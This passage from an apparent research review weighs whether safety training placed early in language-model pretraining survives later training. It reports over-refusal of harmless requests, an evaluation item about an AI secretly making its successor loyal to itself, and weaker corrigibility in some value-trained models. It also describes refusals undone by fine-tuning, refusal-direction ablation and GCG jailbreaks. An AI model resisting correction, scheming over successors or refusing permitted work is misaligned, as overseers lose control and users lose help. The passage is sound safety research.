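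The difference between blur and shuffled labels matters for the pipeline. Learning to refuse a request that the model already understands is more like learning a label than learning to detect edges, so by analogy, later training should be able to revise it easily. The validated phase seems more likely than hardening to have a lasting effect, which could be harmful. A corpus of edited prose without slang, misspellings or arguments might act like blurred images. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) gives some reason for concern, because language models of up to 1 billion parameters ended with a higher loss on English when they were first trained on a different kind of data.

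The timing is hard to transfer. The blurred images took up 40 of 200 epochs, a fifth of training, while the validated phase in the running example is 0.5%. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier research offered no systematic way to identify when a critical period occurs, so developers cannot look up whether hardening would fall inside one.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found lasting traces in speech recognition models, but again at a low level. They trained models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, imitating children adopted abroad. In one case, accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates of French. Scrambled audio would have given 25.4%, so the model had effectively lost its ability to recognize German. Yet it still represented German speech a little more like a German-trained model than a purely French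 one did. This trace was concentrated in the lowest 4 of 12 layers and did not fade with further French training. Models also relearned their first language 14% faster than models new to it learned it, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers.

On average, the trace peaked at about 5,000 to 6,700 updates in the first language and then declined slightly. If hardened behaviour left a similar trace, a model could fail every safety test after the web phase and still need less training to harden again. But the trace was almost absent from the higher layers, where one would expect context-dependent behaviour such as refusal to be processed.

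### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if changing the order of the same data changes the resulting model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates path dependence both in theory and in language models. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of chosen training data without training a new model. The paper studies methods that use only the data to be removed, such as gradient ascent, which raises the loss on that data, whereas ordinary training lowers it.

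Their theorem concerns linear models that train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, with each stage penalizing movement away from the previous weights. The two models end with different weights. When both then go through t steps of the same unlearning, the difference between them becomes

difference after t steps = (I + M)ᵗ × initial difference

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the learning rate and the inputs to be unlearned. In the directions those inputs cover, the gap grows exponentially. A small difference that order leaves in the weights can therefore become a large difference in behaviour.

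In the worked example, refusal is harder to unlearn when the model learned it last. Hardening last leaves weights of (0.5, 0.5) and no error on the hardened input, so gradient ascent on that input does not change the weights. Hardening first leaves weights of (0, 0.5) and an error of 0.5, which gradient ascent enlarges at every step until the refusal soon disappears.

Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model in four stages: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. The refusal stage came first, second, third or last, while the other three kept their order. They then tried to remove the refusals with three unlearning methods. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, refusals were slowest to disappear when the model had learned them last. The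 effect of unlearning on other abilities also varied with order, and the damage to mathematics scores differed by more than 20 percentage points between some orders.

A model's behaviour before unlearning did not fully predict these differences. Some pairs of models gave nearly identical predictions beforehand and still diverged during unlearning. So two models can pass the same tests as frozen checkpoints and then respond differently to the web phase.

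These experiments show path dependence, which the case for the pipeline requires. But the refusals that lasted were the ones trained recently, and the pipeline trains refusals early, with much more training afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because every model had already been pretrained, each stage contained only thousands of examples, and unlearning targets refusals directly, which web text does not.

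Two studies of pretraining also suggest limits on how much the earliest stage contributes. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far individual training examples moved the open Pythia models towards their final weights. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around update 40,000 of 143,000 and was smaller early and late in training. An early update could still determine which final weights the model approaches, and this measure would not detect that.

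In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) traced an early advantage to an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what came next. Models that trained briefly on natural language before their main pretraining began with this circuit. Transplanting only the circuit into a randomly initialized model reproduced about 80% of the gain after 30 million words of pretraining. The advantage then faded as ordinary models formed the same circuit, so the gap could close without the first models forgetting anything. The pipeline's control model could catch up in the same way, which would be harmless for safety but would remove the reason for hardening early.

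### Elasticity

Advocates of early alignment often cite *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) to explain why safety training at the end is so easy to undo. Ji and colleagues argue that models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning they tend to return towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

The argument starts from an equivalence between prediction and compression. A model that assigns probability p to the next token can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so lowering the training loss also shortens the encoded text. Ji and colleagues therefore treat training on several datasets as compressing them together. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible responses, with a probability on every branch, and assume that a model can capture the tree only to a limited depth. In the combined tree, each dataset counts in proportion to its size:

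combined probability = sum of (dataset size × probability in that dataset) ÷ total size

A small dataset barely shifts the combined probabilities, so the best joint compression mostly fits the large one.

Their main theorem involves a large dataset D1 (pretraining), a small one D2 (alignment) and a still smaller disturbance D3 (further fine-tuning). Let k be the size of D1 divided by the size of D2, and l the size of D3 divided by the size of D2. When k is very large and l very small, then as l grows

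rate of worsening on D2 ≈ constant × k × rate of worsening on D1

where worsening means less effective compression. If pretraining is 10,000 times the size of the alignment set, the fit to alignment data deteriorates on the order of 10,000 times faster. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series, where the same force stretches a weak spring much further than a stiff one.

They tested two consequences. To test resistance to alignment, they split a dataset into three equal parts, fine-tuned Llama models on each part in turn, and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the responses of later ones, and later checkpoints on the responses of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier responses produced a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though some margins were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. This could also be because a later checkpoint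 has already trained on everything the earlier one had, but not vice versa.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, or of positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training started out better, fell faster and ended worse. The decline then levelled off, which they interpret as the model nearing its pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was steeper in larger models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in checkpoints with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens). Elasticity also appeared when negative training came before positive training, so it does not specifically favour unsafe behaviour.

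These experiments give good evidence that a little opposing data can quickly undo fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, which also assumes that every dataset's probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Ji and colleagues call this assumption the theory's main limitation, and they did not test elasticity throughout pretraining and alignment.

The theorem does not support hardening first. Its model trains on the union of the datasets, so their order does not affect the result. Pretraining dominates because its dataset is the largest. In the pipeline, the largest dataset is the web corpus, so elasticity would pull the model towards web behaviour whether hardening came before or after it.

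The theorem also covers almost none of the web phase. It applies only when the later training set is much smaller than the alignment set, which here is the hardening set, and the web corpus is 10,000 times larger than that. If "much smaller" means up to a tenth of the size, the theorem would cover the first 100 million web tokens, or about 24 updates. Beyond that, one can only extrapolate from the underlying argument, which implies that a dataset as relatively small as the hardening set has little effect.

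A small dataset could still keep its influence if the model learned to treat the dataset's context as separate, although weight decay could erode that influence. The joint solution in the worked example separates contexts in this way, since the model refuses in a chat and continues harmful text elsewhere. The trees cannot represent such a model because they record responses but not the prompts before them.

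Developers would have to put safe behaviour into the largest dataset for elasticity to work in their favour. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, which they consider effective but not cost-effective. Developers could also interleave safe behaviour with the pretraining data, as Minder and colleagues did when they attached reflections to a tenth of documents.

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, found a related effect within single pretraining runs. A model with 11.5 million parameters learned from web text that a girl's name calls for "she", and reached 94% accuracy on test sentences by update 925. By update 3,500 its accuracy was near zero, although the supporting sentences were still in the data. A more common pattern, the general preference for "he", had displaced the rule, and this change was not visible in the overall loss. Models trained on a corpus of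 simple stories, where supporting examples were much more frequent, kept the rule in every run. Adding such examples to the web corpus did not restore it, even at three times their density in the stories, so frequency cannot be the whole explanation.

A model could likewise lose its refusals if the web phase contains far more text in which a request is followed by an answer. Larger models may be less prone to this. Among the public Pythia models, the smallest lost the pronoun rule, while those with at least 410 million parameters kept it.

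### When hardening should survive

Several of the conditions below concern the web corpus rather than the hardening. Developers could check some of them before the web phase begins, for instance by counting the dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and those in which it complies.

| Theory | Condition for survival | Expectation without replay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models, without weight decay | Web text leaves the weights behind refusal alone, or agrees with them | Partial survival, greater if assistant contexts are distinct |
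| AdamW's moving average | Web text keeps renewing the behaviour, or early weights have redirected later learning | Direct effect of hardening disappears |
| Critical periods | The behaviour depends on low-level features that form early | Traces of the validated phase, little lasting refusal |
| Path dependence | Hardening leads the web phase to different final weights | Some difference, not necessarily a safer model |
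| Elasticity | The largest dataset favours the behaviour | A pull towards whatever the web corpus shows |
| Displacement by common patterns | Web text supports refusal often enough, and the model is large enough | Loss if examples of compliance dominate |

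## Pretraining experiments that change when safety data enters

Theory does not settle whether early training changes later learning enough to outweigh forgetting. A direct test would give a model safety data early in pretraining, remove it, and measure what remained after long training on ordinary web text. The closest experiments vary when safety data first appears but then keep it in the mix until pretraining ends. They are therefore better evidence about when to introduce safety data than about whether developers can later remove it without losing its effects.

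### What safety data adds to pretraining

Most of these experiments build on Maini and colleagues, either by reusing their data or classifier or by comparing new models with theirs. Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, mostly on educational web pages, and scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They then treated the pages according to their scores:

- For pages scoring 1 to 3, a language model wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the risks, in formats from podcasts to classroom lectures. A page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
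- Pages scoring 4 or 5 supplied the subjects for dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses and gives a reason. A language model also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics involved, which Maini and colleagues call moral education.
- Where unsafe text stayed in the corpus, they scattered a special warning tag through it, at about 5% of positions.

The tags make possible a generation method called Safe Beam Search (SafeBeam), in which the model develops several candidate continuations at once. At each step, the algorithm checks the probability the model assigns to the warning tag as the next token, and drops the half of the candidates where that probability is highest.

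Maini and colleagues added these measures one at a time. They then post-trained each model on data that included safety examples, and afterward fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a benign set of school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
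| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags and SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Before the mathematics fine-tuning, every model complied with almost no harmful requests. A developer who stopped testing at that point would have concluded that safety data in pretraining made no difference.

The last row combines a change in pretraining data with SafeBeam, a change in how the model generates text. The new data alone cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The rest of the improvement depends on whoever runs the model choosing to use SafeBeam, which someone who had stolen the weights would not do.

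In one of their comparisons, a model trained on the tags during pretraining had an attack success rate of about 8% after the mathematics fine-tuning, while a conventionally pretrained model that was first trained on the tags in post-training had a rate of about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that adding tags late does not remove what a model has already learned. But 8% is also the result for their full recipe, so the two models probably differed in their training on rewritten pages and refusal dialogues, not just in when they were trained on the tags.

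Other researchers have since tested the released model, SafeLM, with less favourable results. When *Beyond Safe Data* fine-tuned it on harmful examples, the attack success rate rose above 75%, and it was still above 60% with SafeBeam. Minder and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless requests, although Maini and colleagues had not found this problem on a different set of prompts. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to the SafeLM base model, it refused only 17.3% of harmless requests, but attacks succeeded more often.

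Maini and colleagues compare their approach to raising children, who meet safe material first and harder subjects later. But they applied every measure throughout pretraining, so their models did not learn in that order. Their results support including safety data in pretraining but don't show when it should appear.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining

Sam and colleagues used the same data and varied how much safe-only text came before the rewritten pages, refusals and other measures.

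| Safety measures start after | Safe-only text first | Text with safety measures | Average on seven capability benchmarks | Score on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion tokens | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 360 billion tokens | 240 billion tokens | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 600 billion tokens | None | 36.1% | 6.0% |

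They measured attack success straight after pretraining, after post-training that included safety examples, and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. At each stage they generated text both with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which draws each token at random from the model's ten most probable choices.

Under ordinary sampling, delaying the safety data often helped. The models whose safety data started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest after both pretraining and post-training. Timing mattered most after the mathematics fine-tuning, where starting at about 20% gave the best result and starting at 0% also did well.

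With SafeBeam, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the warning tag accurately, and the model that started at 0% had trained on tags the longest. Results from linear probes fit this explanation, because the probes separated safe from unsafe pages more cleanly in models that started earlier, especially when the training data included tags.

Sam and colleagues also tested the models against GCG, a stronger, automated attack that searches for a string of characters which, added to a harmful request, makes a particular model more likely to comply. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much more robust to GCG than the one that started at 0%, although starting at 0% had worked best against plain requests. Under ordinary sampling, the starting point made no clear difference.

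These findings come from the February 2026 version. Minder and colleagues cite the study as evidence that earlier safety measures produce more robust models, but this holds in only some of its settings.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning language and general facts before it learns about safety. Safety training that comes too early might compete with this basic learning and teach the model only shallow rules, while later safety training could build on concepts that are already stable. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

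Starting later also reduced the amount of safety data, since the 60% start left less than half as much training with the safety measures as the 0% start. Sam and colleagues point out that if only the amount mattered, starting at 0% should have given the best results everywhere, which is a fair argument that amount is not the whole explanation. However, their error bands come from repeated sampling, so they do not show how much two models pretrained on the same recipe would differ by chance. Each pretraining run took about 5,000 GPU-hours, or around $10,000 at $2 an hour, so many laboratories could have afforded to repeat a few.

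The small differences in capability have a similar problem. Most of the gap between starting at 0% and never starting comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, possibly because the rewritten pages preserved facts that strict filtering removed. But the model that started at 60% trained for 240 billion tokens with the rewritten pages and did no better on TriviaQA than the model that never had them.

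The 20% run is the most informative for the three-phase pipeline because the model trained on a long stretch of safe text before safety training began. It suggests that starting this way does not make later safety training less effective and may make it more effective. It does not show that safe text is a better start than ordinary web text, because no model began on unfiltered pages and then received the same safety measures after 20%. The run also has no equivalent of the web phase, since the safety measures continued until the first test.

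### Why safe text alone falls short

Safe-only text did badly in both studies, and the validated phase might consist entirely of such text.

One possible reason is that a model needs some harmful text to form a clear concept of harm. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, start from the observation that a network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. It therefore stores them along directions that partly overlap, so changing one concept also disturbs others. They define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

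entanglement of concept i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so a value of 0 means complete separation and 1 means that two concepts share a direction. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be smaller than

√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

The toy model had to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, so the minimum entanglement was 0.43. In practice, common patterns averaged about 0.8. A rare pattern was more entangled, and its entanglement fell towards the average as the number of examples of it increased.

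Li and colleagues then trained 1-billion-parameter language models on about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They kept that text constant and added different amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, up to 25% of the corpus. Probes for toxicity were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with the most 4chan text than in the model with none. The more useful change was that more of the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) distinguished toxic from harmless text very well.

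The base models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan posts grew. Li and colleagues also steered the models during generation by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. With steering, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan posts grew, then rose again. Some toxic data made the models easier to correct, but beyond a certain share the added toxicity outweighed this benefit.

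This benefit depends on an order that the pipeline reverses. Li and colleagues trained their models on toxic text first and corrected them afterwards by steering. The pipeline hardens the model before training it on most of the toxic text, when its concept of harm may still be badly entangled. This concept could become clearer during the web phase, but by then no training would connect it to refusal. This is a prediction, since Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text and not its timing, and steering a model may not work like hardening it.

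A simpler explanation is that strict filters remove many useful, harmless pages. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model re-examine 975 documents that SafeLM's classifier had given its highest harm score. The stronger model confirmed only 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. The false alarms included chemical safety sheets and source code. A 10-trillion-token web phase would therefore contain much less harmful text than the 550 billion tokens that the classifier's raw count implies. Inaccurate classifiers may also partly explain poor results from filtering.

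*Beyond Safe Data* identifies a problem that even a perfect page-by-page filter would miss. In its artificial world of invented drugs, saying what a drug does is always acceptable, because patients need to know about side effects, but saying which drug would cause a particular injury is harmful. Small models trained without any harmful statements could still work out many of them by reversing the permitted ones. The models complied with 30.6% of harmful requests when an attacker supplied the first word or so of the answer, and with 43.2% after benign fine-tuning.

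Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings did not help, with rates of 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of an injury brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%. People checking a validated corpus would face the same problem, because pages that each pass inspection could together teach the model something dangerous.

The paper's remedy is Safety Reflection Pretraining, which adds a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. The verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, and the text ends after an unsafe verdict, so the model learns to judge what it has just written and stop if it is unsafe. In the artificial world, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% without hurting accuracy on harmless questions.

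The paper also tested the method on 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. One model was trained with verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, and another with verdicts only in post-training. The model with verdicts in both stages recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both resisted benign fine-tuning. When fine-tuned on harmful examples, the model with verdicts only in post-training soon stopped giving them, while the other continued for longer.

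This is some evidence that practice during pretraining makes a behaviour more durable. But the more durable model also had far more practice, and its verdicts continued to the end of pretraining. Its resistance also depended on mixing 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data and starting each answer with the marker that introduces a verdict. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

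Larger models needed the early practice less. Among models that saw verdicts only in post-training, the ability to recognize unsafe text improved quickly as model size increased from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. The paper suggests, but did not test, that developers of larger models might save effort by adding verdicts only to a later part of pretraining. This would be the opposite of front-loading.

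### Reflections throughout pretraining or only at the end

The best-controlled comparison of early and late teaching is Minder and colleagues' Synthetic Persona Pretraining, released in August 2026. They inserted the assistant's own reflections, guided by a 35-article constitution, into web documents, whereas Tice and colleagues added documents about how AI systems behave. Each reflection began with a special marker and drew only on the text before it. The model could not use the reflection to predict the rest of the document.

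Their largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. One model had no reflections, one had them throughout pretraining, one had them only in a final stage, and one had them in both places. A fifth also had no reflections, and its corpus excluded documents that the researchers' classifier marked as harmful. All five then received the same post-training.

The model with late reflections trained on the same reflections as the model that had them throughout, so the comparison avoids the difference in amount that complicates Sam and colleagues' results. But the late model trained on its reflections in one concentrated stage of about 73,000 updates, which replaced a normal final stage of about 25,000. Only the reflections counted towards its loss during that stage.

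Minder and colleagues tested the models' values with 678 situations, each offering four possible actions, only one of which followed the constitution. The model with reflections throughout chose that action 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the model with none, and late reflections made little difference. In a separate set of moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the model with none and 19 points less often than the model with late reflections.

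In the dilemmas, models with reflections throughout ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity, neither of which appears in the constitution. Across 80 pairs of values that the constitution seems to rank, the two models with reflections from the start agreed with it on 75% and 65%, and the others on 28% to 32%. With only 16 values to rank, no single model's agreement differed significantly from chance.

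The one worrying exception was dilemmas about corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction from people), where the model with no reflections did best. Perhaps a model with firmer values is more likely to act on them when someone tries to change it. A developer who taught values early would want to check this before training on trillions more tokens.

Resistance to jailbreaks showed a different pattern. Minder and colleagues tested the models on eight sets of attacks. For most sets, they counted an attack as successful if any of five responses was harmful. All the models with reflections were more robust than those without. The two that had reflections in the final stage were the most robust, so also having them earlier did not matter for jailbreak resistance.

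#### Growth with scale

The advantage of including reflections throughout training, rather than late, grew with more training on some tests. In the dilemmas, it was about 4 percentage points for 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 19 at the larger scale. On the hardest third of the constitution test, it rose from about 7 points to 14. It stayed about the same on the full constitution test and on jailbreaks.

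Small experiments might therefore miss a real benefit of teaching values early. But a trend across two scales is weak evidence, particularly since the numbers of parameters and tokens both increased, and the confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs. The larger models also trained on more reflections as well as more web text, so the growing advantage does not show that the effect of a fixed amount of early teaching would last through a longer web phase.

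#### Dependence on post-training

Almost none of this advantage was visible at the end of pretraining. On the constitution test, the base model trained with reflections throughout scored 52.1% and the one trained without them scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was also 2.8 points. Most of the advantage appeared after post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant also reflected on the constitution in the first person.

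With ordinary answers to the same prompts, the special advantage in the dilemmas largely disappeared, and attacks on the model with reflections in both places succeeded 39% of the time instead of 12%.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the matching conversations alone could have taught the values. They removed every conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution, then gave the models prompts that would normally lead them to cite those articles. The model without reflections in pretraining never cited them, while the model with reflections throughout pretraining still did so at 21% of its usual rate. It could only have learned these articles in pretraining, so some of what it learned there carried over into the assistant.

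Extra safety examples in post-training could not replace the early reflections. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety prompts from 0% to 60%, and this barely changed the values measured by the constitution test and the dilemmas. Attack success fell sharply with the first 5% of safety prompts and only a little after that.

#### Further training on chemistry

In the test most like a web phase, Minder and colleagues trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, which undid many refusals whether or not a model had early reflections. All the models also did worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those with reflections from the start kept their lead. The replay that restored refusals also reversed most of the decline on values. The chemistry training had damaged the models' ability to answer with a single letter, so the researchers had to reword the constitution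 test. On the reworded prompts, the model with reflections throughout scored about 56%, down from 66.7% on the original wording.

At 1,000 tokens a sample, the chemistry test trained the models on only 60 million tokens. A 10-trillion-token web phase would be more than 150,000 times as long. The loss of refusals after so little harmless training is a bad sign for hardening. The lasting lead in values is more encouraging, but it might disappear over a much longer run. The models had also just been through post-training that reinforced those values, whereas the pipeline doesn't reinforce them until after the web phase.

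### Why values and refusals may respond differently to timing

Minder and colleagues suggest that recent reflections strengthen the refusals a model learns in post-training. Refusing is a fairly narrow behaviour that a model can learn late and quickly if it already understands the request, and it may be just as easy to remove. The researchers found a single direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts, then edited the weights so that the model could no longer use it. Refusals broke down in every model, but models trained with reflections from the start still made better choices in the dilemmas.

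Broad coverage alone cannot explain the more durable values. The model with late reflections gained little, even though it trained on the same reflections, which covered 51 million documents on all kinds of subjects.

The benefit may come from learning a judgement at the same time as the facts it concerns. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues trained a model on the reflections but removed the loss on the harmful documents, so that the model practised judging those documents without learning to predict them. Most of the gain on the constitution test disappeared. Similarly, the model with late reflections had learned the documents long before it learned to comment on them. If this explanation is right, it counts against the pipeline, in which the model would learn most facts during the web phase, without commentary. Aydin and colleagues' proposal to tie values closely to knowledge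 fits the result better.

Later training may also weaken refusals more than values. Almost every example in a chemistry or mathematics set shows a question followed by an answer, which strengthens the habit of answering any question. Few of those examples bear on values, such as whether truthfulness matters more than creativity. But people on the web constantly argue about values and display bad ones, so values that survived training on chemistry could still fade during training on web text.

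Differences between the tests could explain some of the contrast. For refusals, a grader read the model's responses, so any new willingness to answer showed up directly. For values, Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer dilemmas freely. A model could still rank the honest option first but write something dishonest when it answers without fixed options.

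## Experiments with documents that describe how AI systems behave

Refusal dialogues and first-person reflections give a model practice in behaving well. Researchers have also trained models on stories, articles and discussions in which an AI system behaves well or badly, then tested whether the finished assistant behaves the same way. This method would suit a hardening phase, because a model trained on only 50 billion tokens can learn from such documents before it can follow instructions.

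### The main experiment

Tice and colleagues, whose extra documents about aligned AI reduced misalignment, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining. The four main models differed in what that text contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model trained on the text as it stood.
- For the filtered model, Tice and colleagues removed pages that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, along with pages that described robots and similar beings in negative terms. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining tokens, which they replaced with repeats of other pages.
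- A third model trained on the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of documents in which an AI system chooses a harmful action.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus the same amount of documents in which the system considers such an action and decides against it.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the current system's. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which a model picks the bad action, so guessing at random would give 50%.

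Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 based on a textbook. For each article question, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents of each kind, set in similar situations. They wrote none for the textbook questions, which therefore test whether the effect extends beyond the situations the documents cover.

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
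|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| With misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| With aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The pipeline could hardly rely on removal, because even if developers kept discussion of AI out of the validated phase, a 10-trillion-token web phase would bring back about 930 billion tokens of the kind this filter caught. The filter was broad, though, and also caught many harmless pages.

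All four models received the same post-training, first on about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then with preference tuning. The last column gives results when the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 35% of the time, and the model trained with aligned documents chose it 13% of the time.

The 34% baseline is weak, however. With the same instruction, the finished OLMo 2 model of similar size had a misalignment rate of 8%, so a fuller version of ordinary training can apparently do as well without these documents. The safety examples in post-training also mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and think it may explain why the model trained on aligned documents got slightly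 worse after post-training in some settings.

### When misaligned documents helped

Before post-training, the model with misaligned documents was the worst of the four on article questions. After post-training it was the second best.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Li and colleagues had proposed something similar for toxic text. But part of the improvement came before post-training. The misalignment rate dropped sharply over the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, while the model was still training on the same proportion of misaligned documents. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this and trained only one model per condition, so the drop could be a quirk of that run.

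The benefit also depended on when the documents appeared. Models that trained on misaligned documents only in midtraining, or only at the very end, had misalignment rates of 42% and 43% respectively after post-training, higher than the unfiltered model's 34%. This explains an apparent contradiction with the first version of the study, from December 2025. In that version, Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents only during midtraining and found that they still did harm after post-training.

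### Throughout training or only near the end

Tice and colleagues made the same comparison with aligned documents. One model's training data included them throughout pretraining and midtraining. Another's included them only in midtraining, the last 9% of the run. A third model completed ordinary pretraining and midtraining, then trained on another billion tokens, half from aligned documents and half repeated from midtraining.

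The last column below applies the retention formula to post-training, with the unfiltered model as the control.

| Aligned documents added | Tokens of documents | Misalignment before post-training | Misalignment after post-training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% | 0.68 |
| In midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% | 0.51 |
| In the final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% | 0.55 |

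The documents had the largest immediate effect when they came last, but more of that effect then disappeared. Spreading them throughout gave the highest retention under all four system prompts (standing instructions to the assistant) tested. The early start may not explain this, because that model had also trained on eleven times as many of the documents, and they continued until post-training.

The two late conditions used the same amount, so comparing them is a fairer test of timing. On the article questions, the model that trained on the documents last did better after post-training under every system prompt. Minder and colleagues also matched the amount, but found that models learned values better from reflections throughout pretraining than from late ones. Their reflections commented on the web documents, which may explain the difference.

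None of these models was trained on the documents only early in pretraining. That condition would be among the closest tests of the web phase. The researchers could put all 5 billion tokens of documents into the first tenth of pretraining and continue with 450 billion tokens of ordinary web text, then compare the result with a run that places the same documents in the last tenth. They estimate that a complete run costs about $35,000 and that generating a billion tokens of documents costs about $500, so many research groups could afford the experiment.

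### Survival under later training

Tice and colleagues trained their finished assistants further on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The misalignment rates stayed close to their levels after post-training. If the models had been elastic in the sense Ji and colleagues propose, the rates should have drifted back towards their levels before post-training.

The first version of the study reported that drift after about 120 million tokens. The researchers wrote that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves" and withdrew the claim, because a longer test with a slightly different mixture did not reproduce the drift.

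The newer result is only mildly encouraging. Models without aligned documents also stayed the same, so the extra training may have been too weak to change any of them. The multiple-choice questions came from data the models had already trained on during midtraining. A 10-trillion-token web phase would be nearly 14,000 times as long as the extra training and would contain a lot of new text about AI.

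Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. All of the models became misaligned on unrelated subjects too, and the aligned documents did not consistently protect against this.

#### Compassion for animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, studied concern for animals, a value that ordinary safety training largely ignores. They trained one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with this concern, and a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. Another language model then graded both copies' written answers to 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management, with higher scores for more compassionate reasoning.

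| Unrelated fine-tuning | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After fine-tuning on 5,000 examples unrelated to animals, the copy trained on documents had almost lost its lead over the copy trained on answers. It may still have kept some compassion, because both copies had trained on material about animals, and the unrelated fine-tuning raised the second copy's score for unclear reasons. The comparison also favoured the documents at the start, because they supplied about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text, while the answers supplied 0.2 million. In a separate comparison with documents about urban density, the animal documents increased compassion towards people, and this effect persisted after fine-tuning.

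Brazilek and Tidmarsh used their documents to train a model that was already an assistant, and they suggest that Tice and colleagues found a more durable effect because that team started from base models. If so, introducing the documents earlier might help. But in another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh did start from a base model, and supervised fine-tuning still greatly reduced its compassion. Reinforcement learning towards general helpfulness did not, so the kind of later training may matter more than the starting point.

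#### A few examples that contradict the documents

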